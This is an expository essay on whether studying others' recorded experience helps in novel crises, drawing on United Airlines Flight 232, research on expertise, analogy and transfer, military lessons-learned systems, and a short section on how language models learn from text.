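# Learning from other people's recorded experience as preparation for novel crises

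## What is being asked, and the terms needed to ask it

People who may face emergencies at work spend much time studying those that others have faced. Pilots read accident reports, army officers walk over old battlefields, hospital doctors meet to review deaths and near misses, and fire services circulate accounts of fires that killed their own crews. Much of the value is clear, because the same thing may happen again and a reader who recognises it will know what to do. It is harder to establish whether studying records also helps with an emergency that none of them describes. Psychologists, military trainers and, more recently, developers of AI systems have worked on that question, mostly separately.

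### United Airlines Flight 232

People often cite a crash in Iowa as proof that studying other people's recorded experience helps in a novel crisis. On July 19, 1989, a United Airlines DC-10, an airliner with an engine under each wing and a third in the tail, was cruising at 37,000 feet with 296 people aboard when a rotating disk in the tail engine broke apart. The debris disabled all three hydraulic systems, which move the control surfaces on the wings and tail, and the DC-10 has no manual backup for them. The airplane began a descending right turn and did not respond to the control column. The captain, Al Haynes, cut the thrust of the left engine, and the wings came back toward level. For about 45 minutes the crew steered with the throttles of the two wing engines. They reached the threshold of a closed runway at Sioux City, where the right wing tip struck first and the airplane broke up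 and burned. Of those aboard, 184 survived. The *Aircraft Accident Report* (1990) of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates air accidents, is the main source for these events.

Dennis Fitch, one of the people at the controls, had boarded as a passenger. He was an off-duty United check airman, a pilot who trains and examines other pilots, and he reached the cockpit about thirteen minutes after the engine failed. Popular accounts add that he had studied the crash of Japan Air Lines Flight 123, a Boeing 747 that lost its hydraulics in 1985 and hit a mountain, killing 520 people, and that he had then practised flying with only the throttles in a simulator. If so, Flight 232 is close to a perfect case of learning from a record, because Fitch read about a disaster, worked out what he would do, and did it four years later.

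Fitch may well have read about Flight 123, but the evidence that he rehearsed for a repeat of it is poor, and the captain's testimony is against it. In *The Crash of United Flight 232*, a talk at a NASA research centre, Haynes (1991) said that the four pilots in the cockpit had 103 years of flying experience between them, but that none had practised one minute of what they had to do. He had hoped that an instructor would know something the crew did not. He recalled that Fitch spent his first minutes suggesting things the others had already tried, and then asked how he could help. Haynes might not have heard about a private session in a simulator, but Fitch's own recollections don't support the story either. In the NTSB's history of the flight, the earlier experience Fitch mentions is of approaches without flaps and slats, the wing panels that let an airliner fly slowly. From these he knew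 that engine power would have to control the descent. In NASA's *Aviation Experts Hear From Eyewitness to Disaster*, an article on a talk he gave years later, he credits innovative thinking and teamwork.

The industry seems to have drawn a discouraging lesson from Flight 123. According to Chris Wright Media (2020), the crash strengthened the view that nothing could be done after a total loss of hydraulics, so pilots did not drill for it.

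The crew had improvised steering by throttle before Fitch arrived. Haynes and his first officer, Bill Records, were hauling on their control columns with both hands and letting go to move one throttle at a time, because the tail engine's jammed throttle kept them from gripping the other two together. Fitch stood between the seats, took one throttle in each hand and responded to the pilots' calls. The job needed a third pair of skilled hands more than special knowledge. Earlier practice helped indirectly. Fitch had practiced approaches without flaps, and United's crews had rehearsed losing two hydraulic systems with the third still working.

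Lessons from past accidents did reach the cockpit, but indirectly, through training. Since 1980 United had taught what came to be known as cockpit resource management, which trains junior crew to speak up and captains to draw on everyone present. Haynes traced the course to crashes in which crews had deferred to a mistaken captain. He also praised Records for taking the controls at once while the others dealt with the engine, and recalled an airliner that flew into the ground in the Everglades while its whole crew worked on a fault. The training turned this secondhand experience into habits that apply in almost any emergency. Like Haynes, the NTSB took the pilots' cooperation as a sign of the training's value, but both judgements rest on a single crew, with no untrained crew for comparison.

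The NTSB then asked whether other pilots could learn to do the same. It ordered a re-enactment in a DC-10 simulator, checked against the flight recorder, in which line captains, training pilots and test pilots flew the damaged airplane on the wing engines alone. They could control speed, direction, touchdown point or rate of descent separately, but almost never all together, partly because a change of thrust could take 20 to 40 seconds to have its full effect. A pilot therefore had to foresee every correction for the last half minute of the flight. The NTSB called a landing at a chosen point and speed "a highly random event" and judged the manoeuvre "not trainable". The manufacturer sent DC-10 operators a letter with what advice the exercise had produced. The Philadelphia Inquirer's obituary of Fitch, *Recalling a hero in '89 air ordeal* (2012), reported that nobody who tried the flight in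 a simulator afterwards made a survivable landing. James Albright, a pilot who had trained to land a four-engine jet without flight controls, thought reaching a runway at all was next to impossible.

That verdict concerns landing. An earlier DC-10 flight suggests that rehearsal might help a crew keep a crippled airplane in the air and bring it near an airport. Air & Space Magazine's *A Tale of Two DC-10s* describes how Bryce McCormick, an American Airlines captain, was uneasy in 1972 that his new airplane had no manual backup. He spent hours in a simulator with all the hydraulics failed and learned to turn, climb and descend using the engines. Later that year a cargo door blew out over Ontario, collapsing part of the cabin floor and damaging the controls. McCormick pushed the wing engines to full power to bring the nose up, steered back to Detroit by varying the thrust on either side, and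 landed with everyone alive. However, he still had sluggish ailerons (the surfaces that bank the airplane) and some use of the elevators on the tail. He had also learned the technique by asking himself what would happen if the systems failed, not from any accident.

A single rescue in the air is weak evidence for the argument. Haynes put luck first among the reasons people survived. The weather was calm and clear, it was daylight, and the country below was flat. Both of Sioux City's big hospitals were changing shifts, and 285 members of the Air National Guard happened to be on duty at the airport. People also tell the story because so many lived. The crew of Flight 123 also had only their engines to steer with, but nobody cites them as an example of what preparation or quick thinking can do. Reading, practice, crew training and invention were all present in one cockpit, and no one can repeat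 the approach without one of them to see how much it mattered.

### The terms, with examples

*Secondhand experience* is what a learner gains from a story, case study, report, log or other record of events that happened to someone else. A pilot who reads the report on Flight 123 gains secondhand experience. McCormick's hours in the simulator do not count, because he faced the problem himself.

A *novel crisis* is an urgent, high-stakes situation that differs from every case the learner has met, in a way that changes the right response. The last condition matters most because every emergency is new in some respect, such as the weather. Flight 232 was novel in the stronger sense because its crew had lost all three hydraulic systems and could not fly with the control column, as they could have after losing two. Novelty also depends on who is facing the event, so the same failure would have been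 less novel to McCormick than it was to Haynes.

The Japanese psychologists Giyoo Hatano and Kayoko Inagaki distinguished two kinds of skill in *Two Courses of Expertise* (1986). *Routine expertise* is fast, accurate performance on familiar kinds of problem, and a person can have it without knowing why the procedure works. *Adaptive competence* is the ability to respond well when familiar procedures do not fit, which requires enough understanding to change a procedure or make up a new one. Most researchers call this "adaptive expertise." The crew of Flight 232 gave a small example of each. The flight engineer, Dudley Dvorak, opened the checklist for an engine failure and read out the first step, as crews had done many times in training. The throttle would not close. The next step was to shut off the fuel, but that lever would not move either, so the crew stopped the fuel with a separate control,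 the firewall shutoff. Steering by thrust was also a departure from familiar procedure, on a far larger scale. Katerina Bohle Carbonell and colleagues, who reviewed the research in *How Experts Deal with Novel Situations* (2014), also place the difference at the point where the task changes. On familiar work, the two kinds of expert may be impossible to tell apart.

*Transfer* is the effect of earlier learning on a different task. It is *near* if the tasks are alike and *far* if they are not. An example of very near transfer is the 1987 drill in which the emergency services at Sioux City rehearsed the crash of a wide-bodied airliner with 150 survivors, on the closed runway that Flight 232 would reach two years later. The drill exposed shortages, and the organisers brought the surrounding towns into the plan. The pilots' use of cockpit resource management was much farther transfer, because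 Haynes believed that the course had started as management training, and it helped four people share a job that none of them had done before.

Transfer can be "far" in several ways at once. *When and Where Do We Apply What We Learn?* (Susan Barnett and Stephen Ceci, 2002) separates what a person learns from the context in which they have to use it. Content covers the type of skill, the change in performance that counts as success, and how much the learner must remember unprompted. Context covers the field of knowledge, the physical place, the time elapsed, the purpose, the social setting and the medium. On that scheme, the Sioux City drill was far from the crash only in time. Researchers who disagree about whether far transfer happens may be measuring different kinds of distance.

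Earlier learning can also make performance on a new task worse, which is called *negative transfer*. Without working controls, the DC-10 rose and fell in a slow cycle of about a minute, called a phugoid. Haynes explained that to damp it, the pilots had to add power as the nose dropped and the airplane gathered speed, then close the throttles as the nose rose and the speed fell towards a stall, the opposite of what they would normally do. They also kept moving the control columns long after they were fairly sure that these did nothing. Haynes doubted that he could have let go after almost forty years of holding on to something.

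The *surface features* of a case are how it looks, including the setting, objects and wording. Its *structural features* are the relations that determine what will work in it. Like Flight 232, McCormick's 1972 flight was a DC-10, began with a bang and a lurch to the right, and reached an airport by steering with its engines, but McCormick still had some working controls. Flight 123, which crashed in Japan, was a different make of airplane with four engines and a different original fault, but like Flight 232 it had lost its hydraulics. A pilot on Flight 232 who searched his memory by appearance would pick the 1972 flight and expect to land on his wheels. Flight 123 was the closer guide to how the airplane would behave.

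In an *ill-structured domain*, cases with the same name differ so much that no general rule settles what to do. Engine failure with flying debris comes close to this. The NTSB's list of earlier examples includes a takeoff that the crew abandoned before fire destroyed the airplane, a turbine assembly that fell off and hit the ground, a punctured fuel tank, and fan fragments that broke a cabin window, through which a passenger was lost. The checklist for shutting down the engine covers part of each case but little of the rest, such as a fire on the runway or a hole in the cabin at altitude.

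### Language models as a second test

A language model is a neural network, a large mathematical function whose output depends on billions of adjustable numbers. In training, a program feeds it passages of text, has it predict each next word or piece of a word, and adjusts the numbers slightly to make the actual next piece more probable. After training on trillions of these pieces from books, websites and documents, the model can continue almost any kind of text, including a question about an emergency. Developers then train it further on worked examples, ratings of its answers and tasks it attempts by trial and error.

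Nearly everything such a model knows about a failing airliner therefore comes from what other people wrote. Nobody can separate what Fitch learned by reading from what he learned in roughly 23,000 hours of flying, but a model has read about flying without ever having flown. The separation is still imperfect, because trial and error is itself a kind of practice. The report on Flight 232 has also been public for decades and is very probably in models' training text, so a model that recommends steering by throttle may only be repeating what the crew did at Sioux City.

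For both people and models, the first question is whether secondhand experience helps in unfamiliar situations, and the second is how an observer can tell adaptation from recall. Answering the first depends on answering the second, because a correct response to a problem that only looks new is no evidence that the learner could handle a problem that is actually new.

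## How a recorded case could help in a situation it does not match

In a novel crisis, copying what people did in a recorded case will be wrong or not enough, so if reading about the case helps, it must help in another way. Psychologists have proposed that the reader may learn patterns to recognise, work out a general scheme from several cases, or remember many cases and build a response from pieces of them. Sceptics think little of this happens, either because the important part of a skill is never written down or because people seldom apply what they learn from one kind of problem to another.

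### Recognising a pattern

In the 1980s the psychologist Gary Klein and two colleagues studied how fire company commanders decide what to do when they have no time to weigh alternatives. The commanders usually thought of only one option and needed no other, though the researchers had expected them to compare two. Klein called this *recognition-primed decision* making. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) describes the process.

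Cues such as the way the flames are spreading remind the commander of a pattern from earlier fires and of an action that would normally work. The commander then imagines taking that action at this fire and, if they foresee no problem, gives the order. Otherwise, the commander changes the plan or, if no easy change would work, imagines the next most plausible action. Other studies have found the same process in system design, military command and the management of offshore oil installations.

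A recorded case could help with two of these steps. It could add a pattern to the commander's stock, and it could help the commander imagine what might happen, since someone who has read about a floor giving way can picture it happening at the current fire. This is consistent with Klein's account. He and Kahneman credit the commanders' stock of patterns to "both real and virtual experience", and they suppose that an experienced commander has imagined many fires while thinking and talking about the work. However, nobody has counted how many patterns came from talk and how many from fires.

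Klein's co-author, Daniel Kahneman, had spent much of his career running experiments in which intuition failed. In the Israeli army he had assessed candidates for officer training, confident that he could tell who would do well. Results from the training school showed that his predictions were nearly worthless, yet he remained just as confident. He and Klein expected to disagree, but they settled on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment must be regular enough to give reliable signs of what is happening or about to happen, and the expert must have learned those signs through long practice with quick, clear feedback. A building probably gives signs before it collapses, whereas public information gives almost none about where a share price will go. The expert's own confidence is a poor guide, because an intuition feels much the same whether or not it rests on skill.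 According to Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, researchers have broadly agreed since the 1990s that expert judgement develops only under conditions that they can specify.

A story does not meet the practice condition well. Its outcome gives the reader some feedback, but on somebody else's decision. Readers often know the ending before they make a guess, so they never find out that their guess would have been wrong. The cues are also described in words, so a firefighter can read that the floor felt soft without learning how soft it felt.

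The best evidence that cues can be taught in words comes from nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit, who could tell that an infant was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests showed it. At first they could not explain how. Researchers questioned them about particular infants and listed the signs, some of which were missing from the medical literature and a few of which were the reverse of the signs in adults. Nurses at another hospital confirmed the list, and the researchers turned it into a course for newcomers, which spread widely. Kahneman and Klein give no figures on whether nurses who took the course caught more infections. Those nurses also went on to work with sick infants, where they could check the signs against what happened next. Readers of accident reports can seldom do this, because the accidents are rare. On this account, reading tells people which signs to look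 for, but they still need practice to recognize them.

In a novel crisis, the first pattern that comes to mind may be the wrong one. McCormick's 1972 flight would have been the wrong pattern for the crew of Flight 232 because his controls still partly worked. A pilot can catch such a difference through mental simulation only by knowing that it matters.

Klein answers that real experts notice when a situation fits no pattern they know. Some physicians, for instance, realise that a patient's symptoms match no familiar illness and start a deliberate search. Reading cases could also help people notice when a situation is unfamiliar, by giving them a fuller picture of what is normal. Kahneman stresses that professionals skilled at one task often feel equally confident at a related task where they have no skill. He and Klein give the example of firefighters in a skyscraper whose steel has lost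 its heat shielding. These firefighters have had no opportunity to learn how such a building behaves.

### Drawing out a general scheme

Someone who hears that a battery is like a reservoir does not conclude that batteries are large and wet. Size, shape and substance drop out of the comparison, and what remains is that both store energy and release it to power something. Gentner (1983), in *Structure-Mapping*, turns this selectiveness into a theory of how people use one situation to understand another. The familiar situation is the *base*, with objects b₁, b₂ and so on, and the new one is the *target*, with objects t₁, t₂ and so on. A person pairs off the objects and then carries knowledge across by three rules, which Dedre Gentner, a psychologist, illustrates with the old comparison between the solar system and the atom:

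- Attributes, which describe a single object, stay behind. The sun is yellow, but nobody infers that the nucleus of an atom is yellow.
- Relations between objects can cross, so that R(b₁, b₂) becomes R(t₁, t₂). Planets revolve around the sun, and electrons revolve around the nucleus.
- Relations that form a connected system cross in preference to isolated ones. The sun is both hotter and more massive than a planet. Only "more massive" carries over to the atom, because mass helps to determine which body goes around which, while temperature has no part in that system.

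Gentner calls the last rule the *systematicity principle*. The connections are relations, such as "causes", between other relations. If the base contains cause[R₁(b₁, b₂), R₂(b₂, b₃)], the target receives cause[R₁(t₁, t₂), R₂(t₂, t₃)].

A pilot comparing Flight 123 with Flight 232 carries over the causal chain, in which failure of the hydraulic systems stops the control surfaces from responding and leaves the crew with only engine thrust to steer with. The pilot leaves out the airline, the manufacturer and the number of engines. The rules therefore direct the pilot to what the last section called structural features rather than surface features.

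Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, explains that comparing two recorded cases makes their common structure stand out, and that learners may then store that structure without the particulars, especially if they have a name for it. Comparison also draws attention to differences between corresponding parts of the two cases. A reader who compares McCormick's flight with Flight 123 should notice that McCormick's crew had some control of the tail and Flight 123's crew had none. The stored structure isn't tied to a particular airline or airplane, so it could apply to an accident that nobody has yet described. Learners also don't need feedback to form it, which makes this the most hopeful account for people who can only read. Experiments on comparison support part of this account.

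However, a scheme or a case is useful only if it comes to mind. Gentner divides the use of an analogy into retrieving a case from memory, mapping it onto the new situation, and evaluating the result. An analogy can be consistent and still false, so evaluation includes checking its inferences against the facts. Retrieval is the weakest step. In early experiments, people who had learned a set of stories and were later given new ones mostly remembered the stories that looked similar, not those with the same underlying relations.

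Critics objected that memorising stories in a laboratory is nothing like using one's own memories for a purpose. Máximo Trench and Ricardo Minervino therefore used popular films that their participants had already seen, such as *Jurassic Park*. They gave people a new situation with the same underlying structure as a film and asked them to make a persuasive argument by analogy. When the situation also looked like the film, 70 percent of participants used it, compared with 30 percent when it did not. These people were looking for an analogy and were not under threat, whereas a crew in trouble would first have to think of looking for one.

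Gentner points out that situations that look alike often work alike, so a case recalled for its appearance is frequently useful anyway. This is less reassuring in a novel crisis, which may look familiar but behave differently. Gentner adds that experts are better than beginners at recalling cases by their structure, perhaps because a field's technical terms name the relations that matter.

In *Knowledge restructuring through case processing*, Boshuizen, Gruber and Strasser (2020) reviewed research on medicine, counselling and psychotherapy, business management and law. They found strong signs that experts who have dealt with many complex cases reorganise what they know into scripts and broad concepts. They think this prepares people for novel situations as well as routine ones. But the studies define an expert in different ways, and professionals mostly deal with their own cases, so the review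 cannot show that reading alone would reorganise knowledge.

### Building from pieces of many cases

Abstraction works if cases share enough structure. Rand Spiro, an education researcher, and his colleagues thought that in many professions cases do not. In *Cognitive Flexibility Theory* (Spiro, Coulson and colleagues, 1988), they argue that in an ill-structured domain learners cannot tell from a general principle what to do or when the principle applies.

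Spiro and colleagues concluded that cases are essential. In a well-structured field, a teacher can use an example to illustrate a principle and then forget the example. In an ill-structured one, much of the useful knowledge exists only in the details of particular cases, so the learner has to remember them. An expert facing a new case sees that parts of it resemble different precedents, and pieces together an understanding from them. Commoncog's *The Best Way to Learn From Other People's Experiences*, an essay for business readers, quotes a line from Spiro's later work that sums up the theory: "Adaptive responses are novel; their ingredients are often not."

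To prepare learners for this, the researchers cut cases into short segments and tagged each segment with its themes. Twenty cases of ten segments each would give 200 segments, linked through perhaps fifteen themes. A computer program about heart disease led medical students back and forth among the segments, so that they saw the same patient several times, alongside different cases each time. The researchers compared this to learning a landscape by crossing it in many directions. *Knowledge Acquisition for Application* (Spiro, Feltovich and colleagues, 1992), a report for the US Army, describes a similar program that teaches military strategy through battles.

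Their studies of medical students had convinced them that learners tend to do the opposite. They listed seven habits of oversimplification, which they traced partly to introductory teaching that had worked well at its own level:

1. Treating irregular things as regular, for instance by taking a superficial likeness between cases as a deep one, or a changing process as a fixed state.
2. Understanding a subject through a single analogy, typical example or theory.
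3. Reasoning from general concepts, with too little knowledge of how actual cases go.
4. Assuming that a concept means the same thing in every context.
5. Applying a fixed procedure as a recipe for new cases.
6. Keeping topics in separate compartments when they affect one another.
7. Passively accepting the way a textbook or teacher has organised the material.

Their account of how students learn about muscle shows the harm in the second habit. A muscle shortens because tiny arms called cross-bridges reach out from one kind of filament to another, pull, let go, and take hold again further along. Teachers often compare the cross-bridges to a crew of rowers, which helps students picture the shape of the arms, their back-and-forth stroke, and the idea of many small pullers. But rowers pull in unison, whereas some cross-bridges hold on while others let go, which stops the muscle from slipping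 back. Because oars can tangle, students came to believe that cross-bridges also tangle and lose their force. Oars also slip through water, while cross-bridges grip a filament and draw it toward the middle.

Teachers' warnings about these limits had little lasting effect, because over time students remembered the core of the analogy and forgot the warnings. Spiro and colleagues proposed using other analogies to correct the first. A turnbuckle, a threaded sleeve that draws two rods together, corrects the idea of what moves where. A woven finger trap shows why a muscle can stretch only so far. A galley in which someone calls on particular rowers corrects the idea that all of them must pull at once. The rowers are still needed because none of the other analogies shows the little arms as well, and no easy comparison covered how the arms get their energy.

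Comparing blood vessels to household pipes misled the students in a similar way. They knew that arteries, unlike pipes, stretch, but they tended to reason as if only resistance, which depends mostly on the vessel's width, opposed blood flow. They neglected the effects of stretching and of the heart's pulse, or mistook them for resistance.

A vivid accident report may affect its reader in the same way as the rowing crew. The reader may know that the next emergency will be different, and even be able to list the differences, but still think it through in terms of the accident. *Accelerated Proficiency and Facilitated Retention* (Hoffman and Feltovich, 2010), a review for the US Air Force, describes how learners protect a simple understanding by explaining away evidence against it. It concludes that people must unlearn as well as learn, which usually takes an experience that makes them lose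 faith in what they thought. Reading is a weak source of such experiences, because a reader can misunderstand a case without suffering for it. Feltovich also worked on Spiro's theory, so the review is not independent support.

The crew of Flight 232 seems to have reassembled pieces of earlier experience, including Fitch's approaches without flaps and the crew's training in teamwork. But those pieces came mostly from practice rather than recorded cases, and it is easy to pick out the parts of a success afterward. The theory needs predictions that could fail, and in Spiro's own experiments the gains on new tasks were often small.

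Gentner's work suggests an objection to the theory itself. A piece of an old case can help with a new one only if the two have something in common, and the themes that link the segments in Spiro's programs are themselves abstractions. Spiro and colleagues came close to agreeing in 1992, when they wrote that general schemes and flexible assemblies complement each other, and that some cases should stay whole in memory to show which combinations are realistic. A commander with seconds to act may also have no time to combine pieces of old cases. Kahneman's concern about confidence applies here too, because an understanding built from plausible pieces may feel right without being right.

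### Reasons to expect little

The philosopher Michael Polanyi argued that people know more than they can tell. A physicist can write down how a cyclist stays upright, but nobody learns to ride by reading it. Philosophers call this kind of knowledge *tacit knowledge*. In the 1980s, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart described a related progression, in which beginners follow rules and experts who have lived through many real situations simply see what needs doing. If they are right, an expert who writes up a crisis must turn what they saw back into rules and reasons, and the reader gets the kind of knowledge a beginner has. Reading more cases would supply more facts and a better vocabulary without making the reader any better at the job.

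The best evidence that tacit knowledge can be recorded comes from the neonatal nurses, who could not explain what they knew when asked but put much of it into words when patiently questioned about particular infants. Hoffman and Feltovich describe a power-industry project in which experts worked through the maintenance of a valve on a virtual model, and their knowledge was attached to the relevant parts. Workers trained on the model were estimated to do the real job five to ten percent faster, a modest gain on a routine task. The objection that tacit knowledge cannot be recorded is stronger for manual skills. The pilots who struggled in the NTSB's re-enactment of Flight 232 may have lacked a feel for the throttles that no report could give them, although the engines' slow response might have defeated anybody.

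Other sceptics accept that people can write knowledge down but doubt that readers can use it in situations very different from the one where they learned it. In 1901 the psychologists Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth argued that improving one mental function need not improve another, even a very similar one. Charles Judd replied in 1908 that any experience might generalise. Psychologists were still arguing in 1993, when Douglas Detterman wrote that almost all reviewers agreed that little transfer of learning occurs.

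One test is whether training in one demanding mental activity helps with others. *Does Far Transfer Exist?*, an article in *Current Directions in Psychological Science*, combined studies in which children learned chess or music or practised holding information in mind. On average, the children made small to moderate gains in general mental ability and school work. But the gains were smaller in better experiments, so weak methods probably produced much of the effect. The recognition account explains why the gains would be small. If a chess master's skill consists largely of tens of thousands of familiar positions, very little of it will help with fractions. By the same reasoning, a report on Flight 123 should help crews that lose all their hydraulics, but few others.

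But chess and fractions are much further apart than two airliner accidents. Barnett and Ceci, who classify the many ways in which transfer can be far, argue that it makes no sense to give a single figure for how much far transfer occurs. In their view, a century of research gives substantial evidence of transfer under some conditions and leaves other important conditions untested. Hoffman and Feltovich add that expert skill is of limited use outside its field, but that experts do solve unfamiliar types of problem within it, so some transfer must occur there.

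That reply does not show how much of the transfer comes from reading, because experts have also practised. Hoffman and Feltovich also point to a paradox in training on difficult cases. Such cases build high skill, but they are usually difficult because they are unusual, so what the learner gains from one may apply only to that case.

### Where the predictions differ

Under all of these positions, reading helps when the same emergency happens again. They differ on whether reading helps without practice, and whether it helps in new crises that are unlike the recorded cases in particular ways. The predictions below follow from the mechanisms, and several go further than the theories' founders did.

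| Position | Reading cases without practice | The new crisis looks different but works the same way | The new crisis looks the same but works differently | No single recorded case fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | Shows readers where to look but builds little skill | Little help, because the familiar cues are missing | Wrong first idea, unless the reader notices an anomaly or imagines the plan failing | Helps the reader to see that the situation is unfamiliar |
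| Abstraction | Helps if the reader compares cases | Real help, if the scheme comes to mind | Less risk for readers who have compared cases and know which differences matter | Little help, because there is no common structure to apply |
| Reassembly | Helps if the cases are many and varied and the reader returns to them | Some help, through whichever parts match | High risk after one vivid case, lower after many | More help than from a general rule or one typical case |
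| Tacit knowledge | Gives facts and vocabulary but not skill | Little help without experience of the real thing | Danger for readers who take knowing about a crisis for knowing how to handle it | Little help; experience and skilled companions matter more |
| Rare far transfer | Helps with close copies only | Little help | No help, and possibly harm | Almost no help |

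## Recording experience: what lessons-learned systems keep and lose

Readers can learn from an event only if the people who lived through it recorded the right things and the record reached those readers. Which things are right depends on how reading is thought to help. Recognition requires warning signs, abstraction requires causes, and reassembly requires the details of many cases. Armed forces run large systems for collecting such material, and auditors and researchers have traced where much of it gets lost.

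Militaries call a recorded finding a *lesson identified* once someone has worked out its cause, a remedy and who can order that remedy. It becomes a *lesson learned* only when the organisation has made the change and works better as a result.

### Following one observation

In late 2023, Israeli infantry moving into Gaza rode in armoured personnel carriers behind a tank or bulldozer that cleared the way, and they tended to stay inside too long while they waited for it. Hamas fighters noticed, and in one attack they hit a carrier with a rocket-propelled grenade from close by and above, killing eleven soldiers. John Spencer, an American veteran who studies urban warfare, describes this in the Modern War Institute's *Learning to Learn* (2025). Israel is not a NATO member, and its army dealt with the problem in its own way, but a NATO officer could have recorded the attack under the procedure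 in NATO's lessons-learned handbook (2022).

The officer first enters an *observation*, a short account of something that turned out worse or better than expected, in the alliance's lessons database. The entry has five fields: title, observation, discussion, conclusion and recommendation. The officer might write that the infantry waited inside their carriers, that a grenade struck one and that eleven soldiers died, then give the main reason and recommend that soldiers get out sooner.

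Some of the experience has already been lost. An observation begins with a gap between what people expected and what happened, so near misses are easy to leave out. If earlier columns had waited in the same way without harm, nobody had a reason to write about them, yet those halts would show how long the habit had lasted and how often it had caused no harm. None of the five fields is specifically for what people in the column saw, expected or worried about, either. Interviews could recover some of this. NATO recommends holding them before the participants disperse, partly because an interviewer can bring out things the witness thought unimportant. Researchers used similar questioning to help the neonatal nurses put their unspoken knowledge into words.

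Next, a lessons officer reviews the entry against a checklist. The entry must be "based on facts and not an opinion", and it must concern a fault in the system, not "just a simple error made by somebody". These rules keep out grudges and trivia, but they also tend to remove doubts, hunches, and individual slips that might show a pattern if someone collected enough of them. A reviewer who blamed the attack on one slow commander could reject the entry. It would then go to an archive outside the shared library, where only the database's managers could retrieve it.

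If the entry survives, lessons staff and specialists look for the root cause. This reduces details such as the street, the light and the length of the halt to an explanation. Spencer's account gives two explanations: the soldiers got out too late, and Hamas had found a way around the system that protects the vehicles against incoming rockets. The first points to a new drill and the second to new equipment, so the remedy depends on which one the analyst calls the root cause. Once a senior officer endorses the analysis, the entry becomes a "lesson identified".

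A different authority may then have to decide whether to act. It can approve the remedy and assign someone to carry it out, or it can "note" the lesson, which leaves it on file without action. If it approves a new drill, trainers write it, units practise it, and someone checks whether soldiers now get out in time, although NATO's definition calls for this check only "when necessary". The entry then becomes a lesson learned, and NATO shares it.

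Most soldiers therefore receive only an instruction to get out early. That works well if the same attack comes again, even for soldiers who have not read about the first one. In a novel crisis they would also need to know the reason for the instruction, because getting out early could be fatal on a street covered by snipers. The NATO form does record a cause, but it keeps few of the warning signs and little of the detail.

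The American systems lose material in other places. The U.S. Army's regulation *Army Lessons Learned Program* (2022) does not require commanders of brigades and smaller units, which do much of the close fighting, to take part unless the Army orders them to. Larger commands encourage units to file a report within 90 days of finishing an operation or exercise. Published lessons must protect the identity and performance of the people and units involved. This makes it easier to be frank, but readers with questions do not know whom to ask.

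Lessons also lose information when they are shared between systems. Garcia de Paredes (2020), who managed NATO's database for three years, describes these losses in *Why Are Lessons Not Learned*. NATO's form has a separate field for the conclusion, where the officer gives the root cause, but the American form does not. Americans "validate" an observation when they accept it as genuine, whereas NATO staff validate a remedy by checking that it worked, so a "validated" American entry may describe a problem that nobody has fixed. After a large exercise in 2018, the US Joint Staff offered NATO more than 200 observations about logistics, but the effort to pass them on to the other participating countries failed because there was no common format. When staff moved exercise records from one system to another, the entries were often incomplete and the people who wrote them had left.

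Garcia de Paredes also argues that no organisation can simply adopt another's lesson. Its staff have to take the lesson apart and reanalyse the original events in light of their own resources and methods. If he is right, the description of what happened is more useful to outsiders than the recommendation, because the description lets them draw a different conclusion.

### What the evaluations found

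In 1995 the US General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined how well the armed services and the Joint Staff collected lessons, looked for recurring problems, passed the information on and checked that remedies worked. In GAO's *Military Training* (1995), the auditors reported that units kept repeating the same mistakes, some of which could lead to friendly fire or badly aimed bombs. They found failures at every stage:

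- Marine Corps officials estimated that they received fewer than half of the reports on major exercises.
- A large Air Force wing did not send its parent command a finding that radar systems had identified friendly aircraft as hostile.
- Only the Army routinely analysed its lessons for trends.
- One Air Force command held more than 4,000 lessons and in 1994 received about one request a week from its units.
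- Regional commanders seldom used planned exercises to test whether a remedy had worked.

An Air Force report on the American intervention in Somalia found that the joint database already listed almost every problem that arose there. The Department of Defense generally agreed with the auditors and blamed limited resources. The audit is strong evidence that information was getting lost, but weaker evidence about the value of records, because few people were using them. The auditors also could not know how many mistakes units would have made without the programme.

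They did find one link to later performance. The Army analysed friendly-fire incidents at its main training centre from 1990 to 1993 and drew up a plan to reduce them, after which the number fell by more than half. This is encouraging, but there was no comparison group, and an unusually bad period is often followed by a better one. The Army was also trying to stop a known mistake at the same place where it had been counting the incidents, which is very near transfer and tells us little about novel crises.

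Evidence of this kind is scarce. NATO's *Lessons Learned* page describes its own checks, in which a team visits thirteen headquarters in a two-year cycle. Lessons officers at each one assess themselves and then go over their answers with the team. These checks show whether a headquarters runs the lessons-learned process, but not whether its troops do better as a result.

The attacks of September 11, 2001 came closer to testing an archive in a novel crisis. Thomas and Schultz (2015) recount in *Lessons about Lessons* that the US Secretary of Defense asked afterwards what American forces had learned from fighting terrorism in the preceding years. Staff searched the joint database and asked commands across the military for more. Their answer took about three months and was not considered adequate. Thomas and Schultz do not explain whether the entries were poor, the search was poor or nobody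 had thought to record answers to that question. The military later replaced more than thirty separate systems with a single one, launched in January 2008. By that August, about half of the main organisations that had it were using it.

In May 2025 the Pentagon's inspector general completed the *Evaluation of DoD Efforts to Collect, and Integrate Observations, Insights, and Lessons* (DoD Office of Inspector General, 2025). Its aim was to assess how effectively the department collects lessons from Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and from its own support to Ukraine, and uses them in doctrine, planning, training and equipment (Special Inspector General for Operation Atlantic Resolve, 2025). The evaluation contains classified information and has no redacted version, so the public cannot tell whether the system had improved since 1995.

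A narrower public audit suggests that the first step, recording observations, was still failing. GAO, by then renamed the Government Accountability Office, found that American units training Ukrainian forces did not consistently enter their observations in the joint system. Department policy required it, but most of the orders governing the training omitted the requirement. The report to Congress also summarises an audit of security at bases in Poland that support Ukraine, where Army units made inspections but did not track whether anyone acted on the recommendations. The Army has since set up a process for tracking this.

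Audits show that people skip steps. To find out why, Dyson, Tull and van der Vorm (2025) interviewed Dutch military personnel and officials about a United Nations mission in Mali for *Battlefield knowledge and barracks reality*. In 2014 the Netherlands took a leading part in a new intelligence unit there, modelled on Dutch experience in Afghanistan. The unit struggled to work with the UN's civilian agencies and with African contingents, and in 2017 it was merged into the mission's ordinary intelligence staff.

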